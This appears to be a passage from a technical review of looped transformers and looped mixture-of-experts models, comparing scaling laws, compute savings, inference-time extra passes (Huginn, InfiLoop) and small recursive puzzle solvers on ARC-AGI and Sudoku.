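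The looped model had a lower loss than the unlooped one at all four sizes tested, up to 54 billion parameters, and at every ratio of total to active parameters tested. Scaling laws fitted separately to each design imply that looping saved 6.8 to 10.0 per cent of training compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 14.7 to 18.0 per cent at 10²¹, equivalent to a compute multiplier of 1.07 to 1.22 across both budgets. The 95 per cent interval is 4 to 14 per cent for the lowest estimate and 8 to 28 per cent for the highest. Whether the saving really grows with compute depends on how the two designs' scaling exponents differ.

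The looped models also did better on tests than their loss alone would predict. Their average score on a suite of 22 tasks was higher in 83 of 96 matched pairs, and their MMLU score was higher in 29 of the 30 pairs where the ordinary model was well above chance. Of the kinds of text examined, computer code benefited most.

According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier study matched compute but gave the looped mixture of experts no extra experts, so it stored fewer parameters. The looped model beat an ordinary dense model but lost to an ordinary mixture of experts, which supports the explanation that looped models fall behind because they have fewer parameters.

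### How much more experts can add

Experts might do more than replace lost parameters. Every pass through a dense model uses the same parameters, but in a mixture of experts, the router, which assigns each token to experts, can choose different ones on the second pass. Another pass could therefore process the token with parameters that earlier passes did not use.

Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, built this idea into a law. They trained models with 0.3 to 1 billion active parameters on 100 to 500 billion tokens, with up to eight passes and up to 16 times as many experts as each token uses. In their law, extra passes raise the effective number of parameters by

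κ₁·m^(−θ)·N_loop·(1 − e^(−(r−1)/(κ₂·m^(−θ)))).

N_loop is the number of active parameters in the shared block, and m is the fraction of all parameters that each token uses. The fitted constants are κ₁ = 0.37, κ₂ = 1.40 and θ = 0.33. Unlike r^φ, this expression has a ceiling. A smaller m raises the ceiling and increases the number of passes required to approach it.

The table gives the total value of the extra passes under each law, measured in copies of the shared block.

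| Passes | r^0.46 | Law with a ceiling, all parameters active | Law with a ceiling, one eighth active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The shapes of the two laws can be compared, but their exact values cannot, because the baselines and training data differed. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi fitted several forms to dense models with up to eight passes, then used them to predict the loss at 16 passes. The form with a ceiling had an average error of 0.009 nats, compared with 0.031 for the r^φ form. Schwethelm and colleagues themselves describe r^φ as an approximation for the range before gains level off.

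More experts therefore make looping more valuable, but under this law, even unlimited passes add less than one new block would in a model that uses an eighth of its parameters. Looping is predicted to be the better choice mainly when memory is tight. For a training budget of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and 3 gigabytes of memory for the parameters, the predicted best choice is two passes. With 10 gigabytes, it is a larger model with more experts and no loop.

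A larger test at equal training compute gave mixed results. A looped model with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.3 billion of them active, trained on about 3 trillion tokens. An ordinary model with 2.9 billion parameters, 0.6 billion of them active, trained on about 6 trillion. The developers did not add parameters to the looped model to make up the difference. With four passes, the looped model scored 31.5 per cent on BBH against the ordinary model's 29.8, and 41.5 on GSM8K against 42.9. It fell behind mostly on factual recall, scoring 27.1 on TriviaQA against 39.8, and its average over 14 tests was 46.7 against 50.2. It also used about 1.5 times as much compute per token when answering.

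### Why gains fade after two passes

Wang and colleagues chose two passes because three or four gave a higher loss at equal compute. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, though not at equal compute. The average gain per pass fell from 0.064 nats with two passes to 0.022 with eight.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Looping Beyond Twice*, traced the problem to two causes. The state grows from pass to pass, as described earlier, which makes training unstable. A shared router also tends to choose the same experts on every pass, so later passes repeat much of the same work. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi found similar repetition. In models with eight times as many experts as each token used, eight passes reached only 1.7 times as many different experts as one pass.

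Their remedy, LOOM, makes each update smaller, feeds the input back in before every pass, gives each pass its own router, and carries forward a running average of earlier attention outputs. He et al. then compared models with 700 million parameters at nearly equal compute. They offset each extra pass by using fewer experts per token, from 26 of 80 in the ordinary model down to three in the model with six passes. The table shows their results, converted to nats, beside those of Wang et al., who compensated for extra passes by making the model narrower.

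| Passes | Reduction in loss, Wang and colleagues (nats) | Reduction in loss, He and colleagues (nats) | Compute relative to ordinary model, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.055 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.082 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.102 | 1.00 |
| 5 | none tested | 0.104 | 1.07 |
| 6 | none tested | 0.103 | 1.07 |

He and colleagues call five passes the best, but the models with three, five and six passes had about 7 per cent more compute than the others. Four passes did almost as well as five without the extra compute. Their result still shows that two passes are not a natural limit.

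The changes that keep the state stable seem to matter more than the variety of experts. In a smaller model with nine passes, removing the separate routers raised the loss by 0.06 nats, while removing the input between passes raised it by 0.34. Without any of the changes, six-pass models failed to train properly. A second pass may help even without varied experts. In Wang and colleagues' models, the two passes used largely the same experts, and the second mostly reinforced what the first had done.

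The large gain in He and colleagues' comparison may be partly due to the baseline, an ordinary model that had only ten layers and used almost a third of its experts for each token. Spreading the same compute over more layers might have helped even if every layer had its own parameters, but He and colleagues did not train such a model.

### A deeper model without a loop

In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) converted a 12-layer mixture of experts step by step into a looped model of Wang and colleagues' design, keeping parameters, compute and memory for attention data nearly constant. They added the loop last. Just before that step, the model had 12 separate middle layers with 44 experts each. The looped model had six middle layers with 88 experts each and ran them twice. Both models performed 18 layer computations per token and stored about the same number of parameters.

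The table shows how each step changed the loss, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. One unit is about 0.1 per cent of the loss, and negative numbers are improvements. AdamW is the standard optimiser, and Muon is newer.

| Step | Change with AdamW | Change with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, less width, smaller experts | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| New distribution of experts, smaller updates in middle layers | −2.6 | −0.8 |
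| Six layers run twice instead of 12 separate layers | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Total | −6.3 | −3.2 |

The loop made no measurable difference. Its effect was smaller than the variation between training runs, and replacing it with separate layers kept the whole gain. Most of the improvement came from making the network deeper and narrower. Part of the rest came from halving the updates in the middle layers, which Tian and colleagues prove is equivalent to changing those layers' optimiser settings, mainly by lowering their learning rate. Halving the updates helped with AdamW but not with Muon. Switching the original 12-layer model from AdamW to Muon improved its loss by 23.6 units, almost four times the gain from the whole looped design.

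Tian and colleagues also tested looping with extra compute. Running the middle six layers of the 12-layer model twice added 31 per cent to its compute and, with the Muon optimiser, improved its loss by 11.5 units. An ordinary 18-layer model with the same compute and number of parameters improved on the 12-layer model's loss by 10.4 units. Training the 12-layer model on 31 per cent more text would have improved its loss by an estimated 13.4 units.

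These results explain why, at equal compute, looped models perform worse than unlooped ones when they are dense but seem to perform better when they are mixtures of experts. A new layer in a dense model adds parameters that another pass does not. In a mixture of experts, a developer can keep the total number of parameters fixed by running one layer with 88 experts twice or building two layers with 44 experts each, and the two designs perform almost equally well. Another pass is therefore worth about as much as another layer when total parameters are equal. Tian and colleagues found only slight evidence that it might be worth more, in the comparison with added compute.

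Wang and colleagues' own experiments do not completely fit this account. Their ordinary 18-layer model had a loss 0.5 per cent higher than their 12-layer one, whereas Tian and colleagues' 18-layer model did better than their 12-layer one. The two teams used different data and training schedules. Wang and colleagues also trained for much longer, using up to about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, while Tian and colleagues' main experiments used about 25. Wang and colleagues suggest that shared layers may be easier to train than separate ones under those conditions. The runs that Tian and colleagues compared with their non-looped model used at most 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, just below the smallest budget at which Wang and colleagues report a saving.

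## Does the gain from looping grow with scale?

In *SMELT*, the looped mixture of experts saved more compute at larger budgets because its fitted scaling exponent was larger, 0.250 against 0.237 for the ordinary design. On the fitted curves, the saving was 15 to 18 per cent at 10²¹ FLOP and 20 to 24 per cent at 10²² FLOP, a budget beyond the largest runs. When Wang and colleagues refitted the curves to random resamples of their data, the 95 per cent intervals for the saving at 10²² FLOP started at zero in the two sparser of their three settings, and one reached 51 per cent.

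If such a saving kept growing, looping would be a new scaling regime in the strongest sense, a compute multiplier that increases with scale. Chen and colleagues designed experiments on dense models to test whether a change of architecture can produce such a multiplier.

### Eight designs, each with its own recipe

Chen and colleagues trained eight designs on fresh web text, each at seven or eight sizes, with budgets from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The ordinary transformers had between 120 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The other designs split their layers about equally into an opening, a middle and a closing block, and combined up to three changes:

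- **A boundary operator** replaces the internal state h with Norm(h) + αe. It rescales the state to a standard size and adds back e, the output of the opening block, with a weight α. It acts before each pass through the middle block and before the closing block.
- **A second pass** through the middle block uses either the same parameters or a separate copy.
- **Growth** means that the model starts training with two passes and switches to four partway through. With shared parameters, the same block simply runs more often. With separate ones, the training program copies the trained blocks, and the copies then learn different things.

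The results depended on whether the researchers tuned each design separately. When they gave the boundary-operator model the ordinary transformer's settings, its advantage stayed constant instead of growing with scale. Using the same learning rate at every size hurt the ordinary transformer most, which made the other designs look better than they were.

The table gives each design's compute multiplier over the ordinary transformer. Three of the four figures for shared parameters follow from the ratios between shared and separate versions that Chen and colleagues report.

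| Design | Multiplier at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Extra middle layers, no operator | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Operator, one pass | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator, two passes, shared parameters | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Operator, two passes, separate parameters | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator, growth from two to four passes, shared parameters | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator, growth from two to four passes, separate parameters | 1.30 | 1.55 |

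Even without a loop, the multiplier for the single-pass model with the operator rises from 1.12 to 1.25. Running the middle block twice with shared parameters adds almost nothing to that. Increasing the number of loops during training adds about 9 per cent by 10²⁰ FLOP. Doing so also helped a plain transformer without the operator, by a similar factor.

Separate parameters beat shared ones throughout, by 6 to 8 per cent with two passes and 14 to 16 per cent with growth. The gap hardly changes with scale, so sharing parameters increases the compute needed by a roughly fixed factor. With two passes, this increase is smaller than the 18 per cent or so that a φ of 0.46 would imply. On fresh text, the best fixed number of passes stayed between one and two at every budget. The growing advantage in these experiments therefore comes from the operator and from adding depth late in training, which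 a loop can do without extra parameters.

### Why later depth might help more in larger models

Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary transformers waste depth in two ways, both of which get worse as models get deeper. Late layers contribute little to the prediction, a problem the operator corrects. Networks also learn simple patterns first, so early in training a deep model runs layers it can't yet use. Growth avoids running those layers until they are useful.

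To measure usable depth, the researchers decoded a prediction from the internal state after each layer and compared it with the model's final output. They defined usable depth as the first layer after the point of greatest difference where the two were within 2 nats. At 10²⁰ FLOP, this was layer 20 in the deeper ordinary model, layer 24 in a model of the same depth with the operator, and layer 36 in the model that also grew. Shared and separate parameters gave the same usable depth.

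Another experiment supports the explanation. When models became wider but stayed 11 layers deep, the operator's advantage no longer grew with scale. However, the operator model also lost its growing advantage when the researchers made it twice as deep for its width, so extra depth alone is not enough. Proportions matter for looped models too. When only the shared block grew and the opening and closing blocks stayed at two and three layers, the looped model fell behind the ordinary transformer at the largest budgets.

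### The comparison with GPT-3

The paper's main result is a 7.4-billion-parameter model that matches the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with 18.8 times less compute. The model used 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP and scored 0.387 on CORE, an average over 22 language tasks where 0 means random guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-3 13B used 2.31 × 10²² FLOP and has an estimated score of 0.385.

This model is not looped. It grew with separate parameters, from 5 billion to 7.4 billion, and from 35 layers to 53.

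In addition, most of the ratio comes from other progress since 2020. According to the fitted curves, the new design's multiplier over Chen and colleagues' own ordinary transformer is only 1.8 at that budget. Chen and colleagues project a larger multiplier, 2.5 to 3.5, on CORE scores. Even with that larger multiplier, an ordinary transformer trained on the same data with the same methods would need about 3 to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to match GPT-3 13B, which is a seventh to a fifth of what GPT-3 13B used.

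Better data explains part of that difference. The 7.4-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. Chen and colleagues estimate that training on the unfiltered collection would take 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same CORE score. They also used the Muon optimiser and several refinements to the transformer that GPT-3 lacked. GPT-3's score comes from a separate evaluation, and Chen and colleagues call the factor of 20 indicative.

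The run is more useful as a test of the scaling law. It used eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and its loss was 0.03 nats lower than predicted. But the researchers did not train an ordinary transformer at that budget, so the run tested only the new design's curve, and the multiplier of 1.8 compares that design with an extrapolated baseline.

### From 1.6 to 3.1

Vegesna and Dahal, who are co-authors of the Chen paper, extend the result to the size of current training runs. They use exponents of 0.1112 for the ordinary transformer and 0.1168 for the design with the operator and growth. If both have the same irreducible loss, the multiplier at an ordinary budget C is proportional to

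C^(1 − 0.1112/0.1168) = C^0.048.

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the multiplier by a factor of 10^0.048, or 1.12. The six tenfold increases from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP together raise it by a factor of 1.94, so a multiplier of 1.6 becomes 3.1.

The whole increase depends on a difference of 0.0056 between two exponents. The next table shows how small changes in the assumptions affect the projection. Every row starts from 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

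| Assumption | Growth per tenfold compute | Multiplier at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents as fitted | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| Both exponents off by 0.001, with a smaller gap | 1.07 | 2.5 |
| Both exponents off by 0.001, with a larger gap | 1.16 | 3.9 |
| Exponents fitted on FineWeb-Edu (0.1095 and 0.1146) | 1.11 | 3.0 |
| Average growth measured between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.09 | 2.7 |
| Irreducible loss 0.01 nats higher for the new design | varies | about 2.5 |
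| No further growth after 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.00 | 1.6 |

Chen and colleagues report standard errors below 0.001 for the slopes and found a similar gap on two collections of text, so the difference is probably real within the range they tested. But those standard errors were calculated as if the irreducible loss were known. The row with a higher irreducible loss is a rough calculation that uses about 1.7 nats as the ordinary transformer's irreducible loss, a value inferred from its published losses. At 10²⁶ FLOP, only about 0.2 nats of reducible loss would remain, so a difference of 0.01 nats between the two irreducible losses would matter, although it would be very hard to detect at 10²⁰ FLOP.

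The length of the extrapolation is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The fitted runs span a factor of about 100 in compute, and the projection extends a further factor of a million. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the paper's recipe would produce an ordinary transformer with about 200 layers and about 1.8 trillion parameters, all used for every token, trained on about five tokens per parameter. Leading models have around 100 layers, use only some of their parameters for each token, and train on far more tokens per active parameter. If the gain depends on models getting deeper as they grow, a developer who stays near 100 layers might get only a constant multiplier.

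### More loops in a model of fixed size

Other studies find that larger budgets favour more loops, which appears to conflict with Chen and colleagues' findings. *Looped Transformers*, a survey from November 2026, attributes much of the confusion about when looping helps to differences in design and evaluation, and this conflict is a good example of that confusion.

Prairie and colleagues fixed the number of parameters at either 140 million or 370 million and divided each compute budget between more loops and more training tokens. The best number of loops grew as C^0.40 and the best number of tokens as C^0.78, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best split therefore has about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as many tokens. These factors multiply to more than ten because compute grows more slowly than the number of loops, since only the middle third of the layers repeats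 and the backward pass covers only about half the loops.

For the 140-million-parameter model, the best number of loops rose from 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10 at 6.4 × 10¹⁹. On CORE, which is scored out of 100, the looped model scored slightly lower than an unlooped one at the smallest budget (7.6 versus 7.9) and higher at the largest (16.2 versus 15.0). At 370 million parameters, the looped model scored 1.6 points lower than the unlooped one at 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 2.0 points higher at 1.28 × 10²⁰.

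But a developer can usually choose a larger model. At 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the unlooped 370-million-parameter model scored 18.1, compared with 16.2 for the smaller looped one. Even with half that compute, the larger model scored 16.8. So making the model larger was a better use of compute than looping, though looping was the better way to keep improving a model that could not get larger.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the best number of passes rose with compute when model size was fixed, but stayed between one and two when model size could grow too. Prairie and colleagues' trend may also flatten at larger budgets. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of 230 looped configurations, uses a formula in which the value of extra passes has an upper limit.

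Alabdulmohsin and Zhai (2025), in *Recursive Inference Scaling*, also fixed model size. Their method, RINS, runs the first half of the layers several times and the second half once. They compared 59 models with 300 million or 600 million parameters, and trained the looped models on less text to keep training compute equal. They later tested models with 1 billion parameters. The ordinary model led early in training, but the looped models overtook it, and their lead kept growing in runs that used as much compute as training an ordinary 600-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, RINS scored 50.2 per cent and the ordinary model 46.0. A model that repeated all its layers scored 49.6, so most of this gain did not depend on which layers were repeated.

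They fitted the loss of the 600-million-parameter models to a power of compute plus a limit. More passes gave a larger exponent and a lower limit. Because this curve holds model size fixed, its limit includes the error from having too few parameters. Looping lowers that error a little, and the advantage appears once the ordinary model has little left to gain from more text. The larger exponent is therefore different from the growing multiplier that Chen and colleagues looked for.

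The corrected Chinchilla formula reproduces this pattern even if running the same layers again helps much less than adding new ones. Suppose φ is 0.46 and half of a 600-million-parameter model runs twice. The looped model overtakes the ordinary one once the ordinary one has trained on about 190 billion tokens, or more than 300 per parameter. With the compute needed to train the ordinary model on 500 billion tokens, looping lowers the loss by 0.007 nats, while training an ordinary model with 1.2 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens instead lowers it by 0.06 nats.

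Alabdulmohsin and Zhai also trained models that skipped most repeated passes at random and had a small extra layer for each number of passes. These models predicted text better than the ordinary transformer even when run without loops, with the same training compute and almost the same size. This suggests looping can improve what the parameters learn, as well as giving the model more computation. Earlier looped designs did not show such benefits. Alabdulmohsin and Zhai report that the Universal Transformer and ALBERT had smaller scaling exponents than the ordinary transformer.

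### When text runs short

The gain from looping itself grows most clearly with scale when a model must train on the same text many times. Chen and colleagues trained models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, repeated ten times. With so little text, larger models overfit. The usual remedy is weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, and larger models need more of it.

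In these runs, the best number of loops rose with compute from about one to about seven. At equal compute, and with the same weight decay for every model, the looped model's advantage over the unlooped one grew from zero to 0.11 nats. Compared with larger unlooped models that used the best weight decay for each size, the looped model needed 2.2 times less compute to reach the same loss.

Chen and colleagues think that overfitting depends on the parameters a model stores, not on how often it uses them. Two results support this. The best weight decay rose as models stored more layers but hardly changed as they looped more. Models with a separate copy of the middle block for each pass did slightly better than looped ones at the two smallest budgets compared, but worse at the three larger ones. In this comparison, the gain came from sharing parameters, which acted as a regulariser, a constraint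 that keeps a model from fitting its training text too closely.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) found something similar with even less text. It followed the rules of the BabyLM Challenge, which limit training to 10 million or 100 million words, read up to ten times, but don't limit compute. As ordinary models grew, their loss on the training text kept falling, while their scores on some tests levelled off or declined.

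Gülbahar and colleagues' looped model reuses a single block. With 27.6 million parameters, trained on 10 million words, its average score over three language tests rose to 46.2 when the block ran 16 times, then fell slightly with more loops. The best ordinary model scored 45.1. When trained on 100 million words, a looped model with 124 million parameters beat an ordinary one with 1.2 billion on a grammar test called BLiMP, but had a lower average because it did worse on word prediction and knowledge of concepts. A looped model with 404 million parameters had the best average, but used much more compute. The researchers say they wanted a way to use more compute on a fixed amount of text, not to save compute.

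*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) provides a fairer comparison because its models used the same compute per answer. With 100 million words of training text, a looped model beat an ordinary 48-layer transformer on BLiMP.

Leading developers are still far from these conditions. Chen and colleagues' models had between 1 and 14 parameters per unique token, while the leading model of 2026 is estimated to have about 0.06 parameters per training token, counting all its experts. The amount of repetition matters too. When Chen and colleagues used 250 million tokens four times instead of 100 million ten times, the best number of passes fell back to between one and two. A shortage of text would favour looping only if developers repeated their data much more, and nobody has tested whether the advantage holds in models trained on trillions of tokens.

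### A growing gain depends on the baseline

Gains that increase with scale have mattered before. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made training 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, measured at 2023 compute budgets. Most of this comes from the two changes whose benefit grew with scale. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance of parameters and training text contributed a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements they counted contributed a combined factor of only 2.6.

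The factor of 352 is an extrapolation, and better-tuned LSTMs might reduce it. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the total. They also point out that methods whose advantage grows with scale are hard to recognise early. Such a method could do worse than its rival in small experiments and better in large ones. This is a reason not to dismiss looping for its small multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP.

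A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain 63 per cent in algorithmic efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient when compared with dense transformers.

Chen and colleagues' result changes in the same way. Their multiplier, which grows from 1.30 to 1.55, is relative to a transformer without the boundary operator. The operator takes almost no compute to run, and some public training recipes for ordinary transformers already feed earlier states back into later layers. Relative to a single-pass model with the operator, the best grown model's multiplier rises only from 1.16 to 1.24, or about 3 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate it would reach about 1.5 at 10²⁶ FLOP. Measured the same way, the multiplier of the model that grows by looping rises from 1.00 to 1.09.

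## How far does a model improve when it loops longer at inference?

The comparisons so far used the numbers of passes chosen for training. A looped model can also run more passes at inference, with the same parameters and no further training. If every extra pass kept helping, the number of passes would be a new quantity to scale after training. In language models, extra passes help up to roughly the number used in training, and then the gains stop. Small models trained on one kind of puzzle can keep improving well beyond that number.

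### Huginn from one pass to 64

Geiping and colleagues trained the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn with an average of about 32 passes, then tested it with 1 to 64. SciQ consists of fairly easy science questions that mostly require recall, while MMLU is harder. Scores are percentages, and random guessing gives 25 on all three tests.

| Passes | Operations per token (billions) | SciQ | HellaSwag | MMLU |
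|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 28 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 52 | 93.9 | 64.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 100 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

SciQ scores have nearly levelled off by eight passes, and the other two by 16. On MMLU, Huginn does no better than guessing until about eight passes, gains six points by 16 and then stops improving. Geiping and colleagues found this S-shaped pattern on every task, with harder tasks levelling off later. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Huginn solved no problems with one pass. For a version made by averaging parameters from late in training, going from 32 passes to 64 nearly doubled the compute and raised the score from about 46 per cent to 47.2 per cent.

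The low scores at the top of the table make the loop look more valuable than it is. Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on 180 billion tokens of the same data. It scored 37.3 on HellaSwag, while Huginn, at the same stage of training, scored 29.2 with one pass and 48.8 with 32. Part of the gain from extra passes only brings Huginn up to the ordinary model's level. Huginn also used about seven times as much training compute per token, so its lead at 32 passes does not show that looping was the better use of compute.

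### What the 50 billion parameters refer to

The original preprint by Geiping and colleagues states that Huginn improves "up to a computation load equivalent to 50 billion parameters". The figure refers only to the amount of arithmetic that 32 passes take per token, and is not a claim that Huginn performs like a 50-billion-parameter model.

Huginn's scores are close to those of OLMo-7B, an early open model. A checkpoint of OLMo 2 32B is a better test of the loop, because it had trained on 800 billion tokens, as Huginn had, and used a similar amount of training compute. The checkpoint scored 79.9 on HellaSwag and 59.5 on MMLU, far above Huginn's 65.2 and 31.4. Huginn did slightly better on GSM8K (34.6 against 32.4) and better on harder mathematics problems (12.6 against 5.7). Those leads may not be due to the loop, because the two models trained on different text and Huginn's contained an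 unusually large share of code and mathematics.

### A formula for the levelling off

Prairie and colleagues trained models with an average of 2 to 12 passes and tested them with up to 24. A saturating exponential fits their losses closely:

L(r) = L_∞ + Z·e^(−z·r).

Here r is the number of passes at inference, L_∞ is the loss the model approaches as r grows, and Z and z are fitted constants. Each extra pass removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the model's loss and L_∞. One 140-million-parameter model, trained with an average of eight passes, had a loss of 3.28 nats with one pass, 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight. These losses imply that each pass removed roughly 60 per cent of the remaining gap, which left little to gain after four passes.

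Under this exponential, a few more passes give nearly all the improvement available from looping, whereas under the power laws for parameters and data, gains continue with each tenfold increase in compute.

Prairie and colleagues also found that L_∞ matches the loss their training law predicts for the number of passes used in training. The decay term becomes

Z·e^(−z·r/r_train),

where r_train is the average number of passes in training. More passes in training can therefore lower the limit, but the model then needs proportionally more passes at inference to get close to it. When they ran models of four sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters, with twice the training average, the gains levelled off near that average.

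A user can therefore trade quality for speed by running fewer passes than the model was trained with, but raising the limit on useful passes requires more compute during training.

### Beyond the trained number of passes

Other language models behave in much the same way. *ARLoop* (2026) trained models with up to four passes, and they did not improve with five to eight. Each pass has its own learned parameters for choosing which earlier outputs to draw on, but training new parameters for the extra passes did not help. *dLoop* (2026) tests a diffusion language model, which refines many tokens together instead of writing them one at a time. The model trained with zero to three extra loops, and its accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.2 per cent with two, fell to 78.2 per cent with three and did not recover with four or five.

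Running one more pass at inference than in training can improve a model's results. In *UpLoop* (2026), a fourth pass raised the average score of a model trained with three from 58.1 to 58.6, almost as high as the 58.7 of a model trained with four. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a larger gain on Sudoku, from 83.2 to 91.6 per cent, when a model trained with two loops ran three. Accuracy eventually fell when models ran many more loops than in training.

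*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) uses the term "extrapolation window" for the range in which extra passes help, and shows that this range can be finite. Its width can also depend on chance. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), some looped models learned to add binary numbers far longer than those in training, while others with the same design failed on numbers only slightly longer than those in training.

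### Puzzle solvers and what drives them

The most striking results for long loops come from networks thousands of times smaller than current language models. Researchers often test them on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids related by a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025, has 27 million parameters. One module updates a plan slowly while another works quickly on details. An outer loop feeds the result back in to refine it, and a learned score determines when to stop. Sapient reported a result of 41 per cent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

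ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* then changed one part of the system at a time. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by about five points at most. The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one refinement added 13 points, and going from one loop to eight doubled the score.

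Most of that benefit came from looping during training. When both ran only one loop at inference, a model trained with up to 16 loops scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Running more loops at inference added less. This resembles Alabdulmohsin and Zhai's finding that training with loops can improve a language model even when it runs without them.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), introduced in *Less is More* (2025), replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. The network alternately updates its working notes and a draft answer. TRM scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A version without attention solved 87.4 per cent of the very hard Sudoku puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme.

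*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a published TRM trained with four recursion steps. The model scored 38.3 per cent after one step, 40.5 after four and still 40.5 after six. The standard test also runs TRM on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and takes the most common answer. This voting helped more than the extra steps, raising the score from 29.3 to 40.0 per cent.

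### InfiLoop and latent overthinking

Longer loops help more on Sudoku than on ARC-AGI, probably because each correct deduction in Sudoku makes others possible. But extra passes can destroy correct work, which *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) calls latent overthinking. In TRM, one bad pass can erase a correct answer because each pass completely replaces the previous state.

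TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, measured by decoding its answer after every update, peaked at 62.2 per cent after 468 layer computations and fell to 58.1 per cent by 1,872. In the second half of the run, TRM changed 20.9 per cent of its correct cells to a wrong digit at least once. Thirty-six updates after solving the puzzles used to track whether solutions lasted, it no longer had the right answer to almost a fifth of them.

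Their remedy, InfiLoop, accepts only part of each new output:

h_t = h_(t−1) + γ_t·(z_t − h_(t−1)).

Here h_t is the state after pass t, z_t is the output of that pass, and γ_t is a number between 0 and 1. With γ_t fixed at 1, the rule is the same as TRM's. InfiLoop calculates γ_t by comparing a learned score for the new output with the scores of earlier outputs, with older scores given less weight. γ_t averaged about 0.40 while InfiLoop searched for a solution and rose to 0.91 on the update that completed a puzzle. InfiLoop kept every solution for at least 36 more updates.

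With 7 million parameters, InfiLoop solved 97.9 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme. It also kept improving at depths far beyond training, which covered about 500 layer computations per puzzle. On a sample of puzzles, Li and colleagues measured these scores:

| Layer computations | Puzzles solved by InfiLoop |
|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5% |
| 1,872 | 90.9% |
| 3,744 | 92.4% |
| 24,960 | 92.7% |

The gains continue beyond 20,000 steps, but they are tiny. The last row took almost seven times as much computation as the row before it and added 0.3 points. At the greatest depth, a rival model that simply damps each update reached 91.6 per cent. TRM reached 83.7 per cent in this test, well above its peak in the earlier one, so the harm from extra passes must depend on how researchers train or run the model.

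Other puzzle models have since done better on Sudoku, including one listed in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) that reached 99.9 per cent. On ARC-AGI-2, InfiLoop scored only 13.6 per cent with two attempts per task. That beats the language models in Li and colleagues' comparison, but those models are from early 2025 and long out of date.

*LoopSight* (2026) shows similar diminishing returns on ARC-AGI-1. After extra training on each task, its model scored 57.9 per cent with four loops, 66.1 with eight and 68.0 with 28.

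### Why puzzle results do not transfer directly to language

These networks learn the specific tasks they are tested on. HRM trains on the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, though not on the answers it has to produce. When ARC Prize removed all other tasks from the training data, the score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. At inference, HRM receives the input grid and an identification number for the task, but not the examples, so it has to have learned in training which rule goes with that number. TRM works the same way, and its score fell from 40 per cent to zero when Roye-Azar and colleagues gave it a blank or wrong number. A language model, by contrast, has to handle requests it was not trained on.

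For Sudoku, InfiLoop trained on a million variations of 1,000 puzzles, all with the same rules as the test. Each puzzle has one correct solution, so the model's state can stop changing once it reaches that solution. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change at every step according to a rule. A model that simulates one has to keep changing its state.

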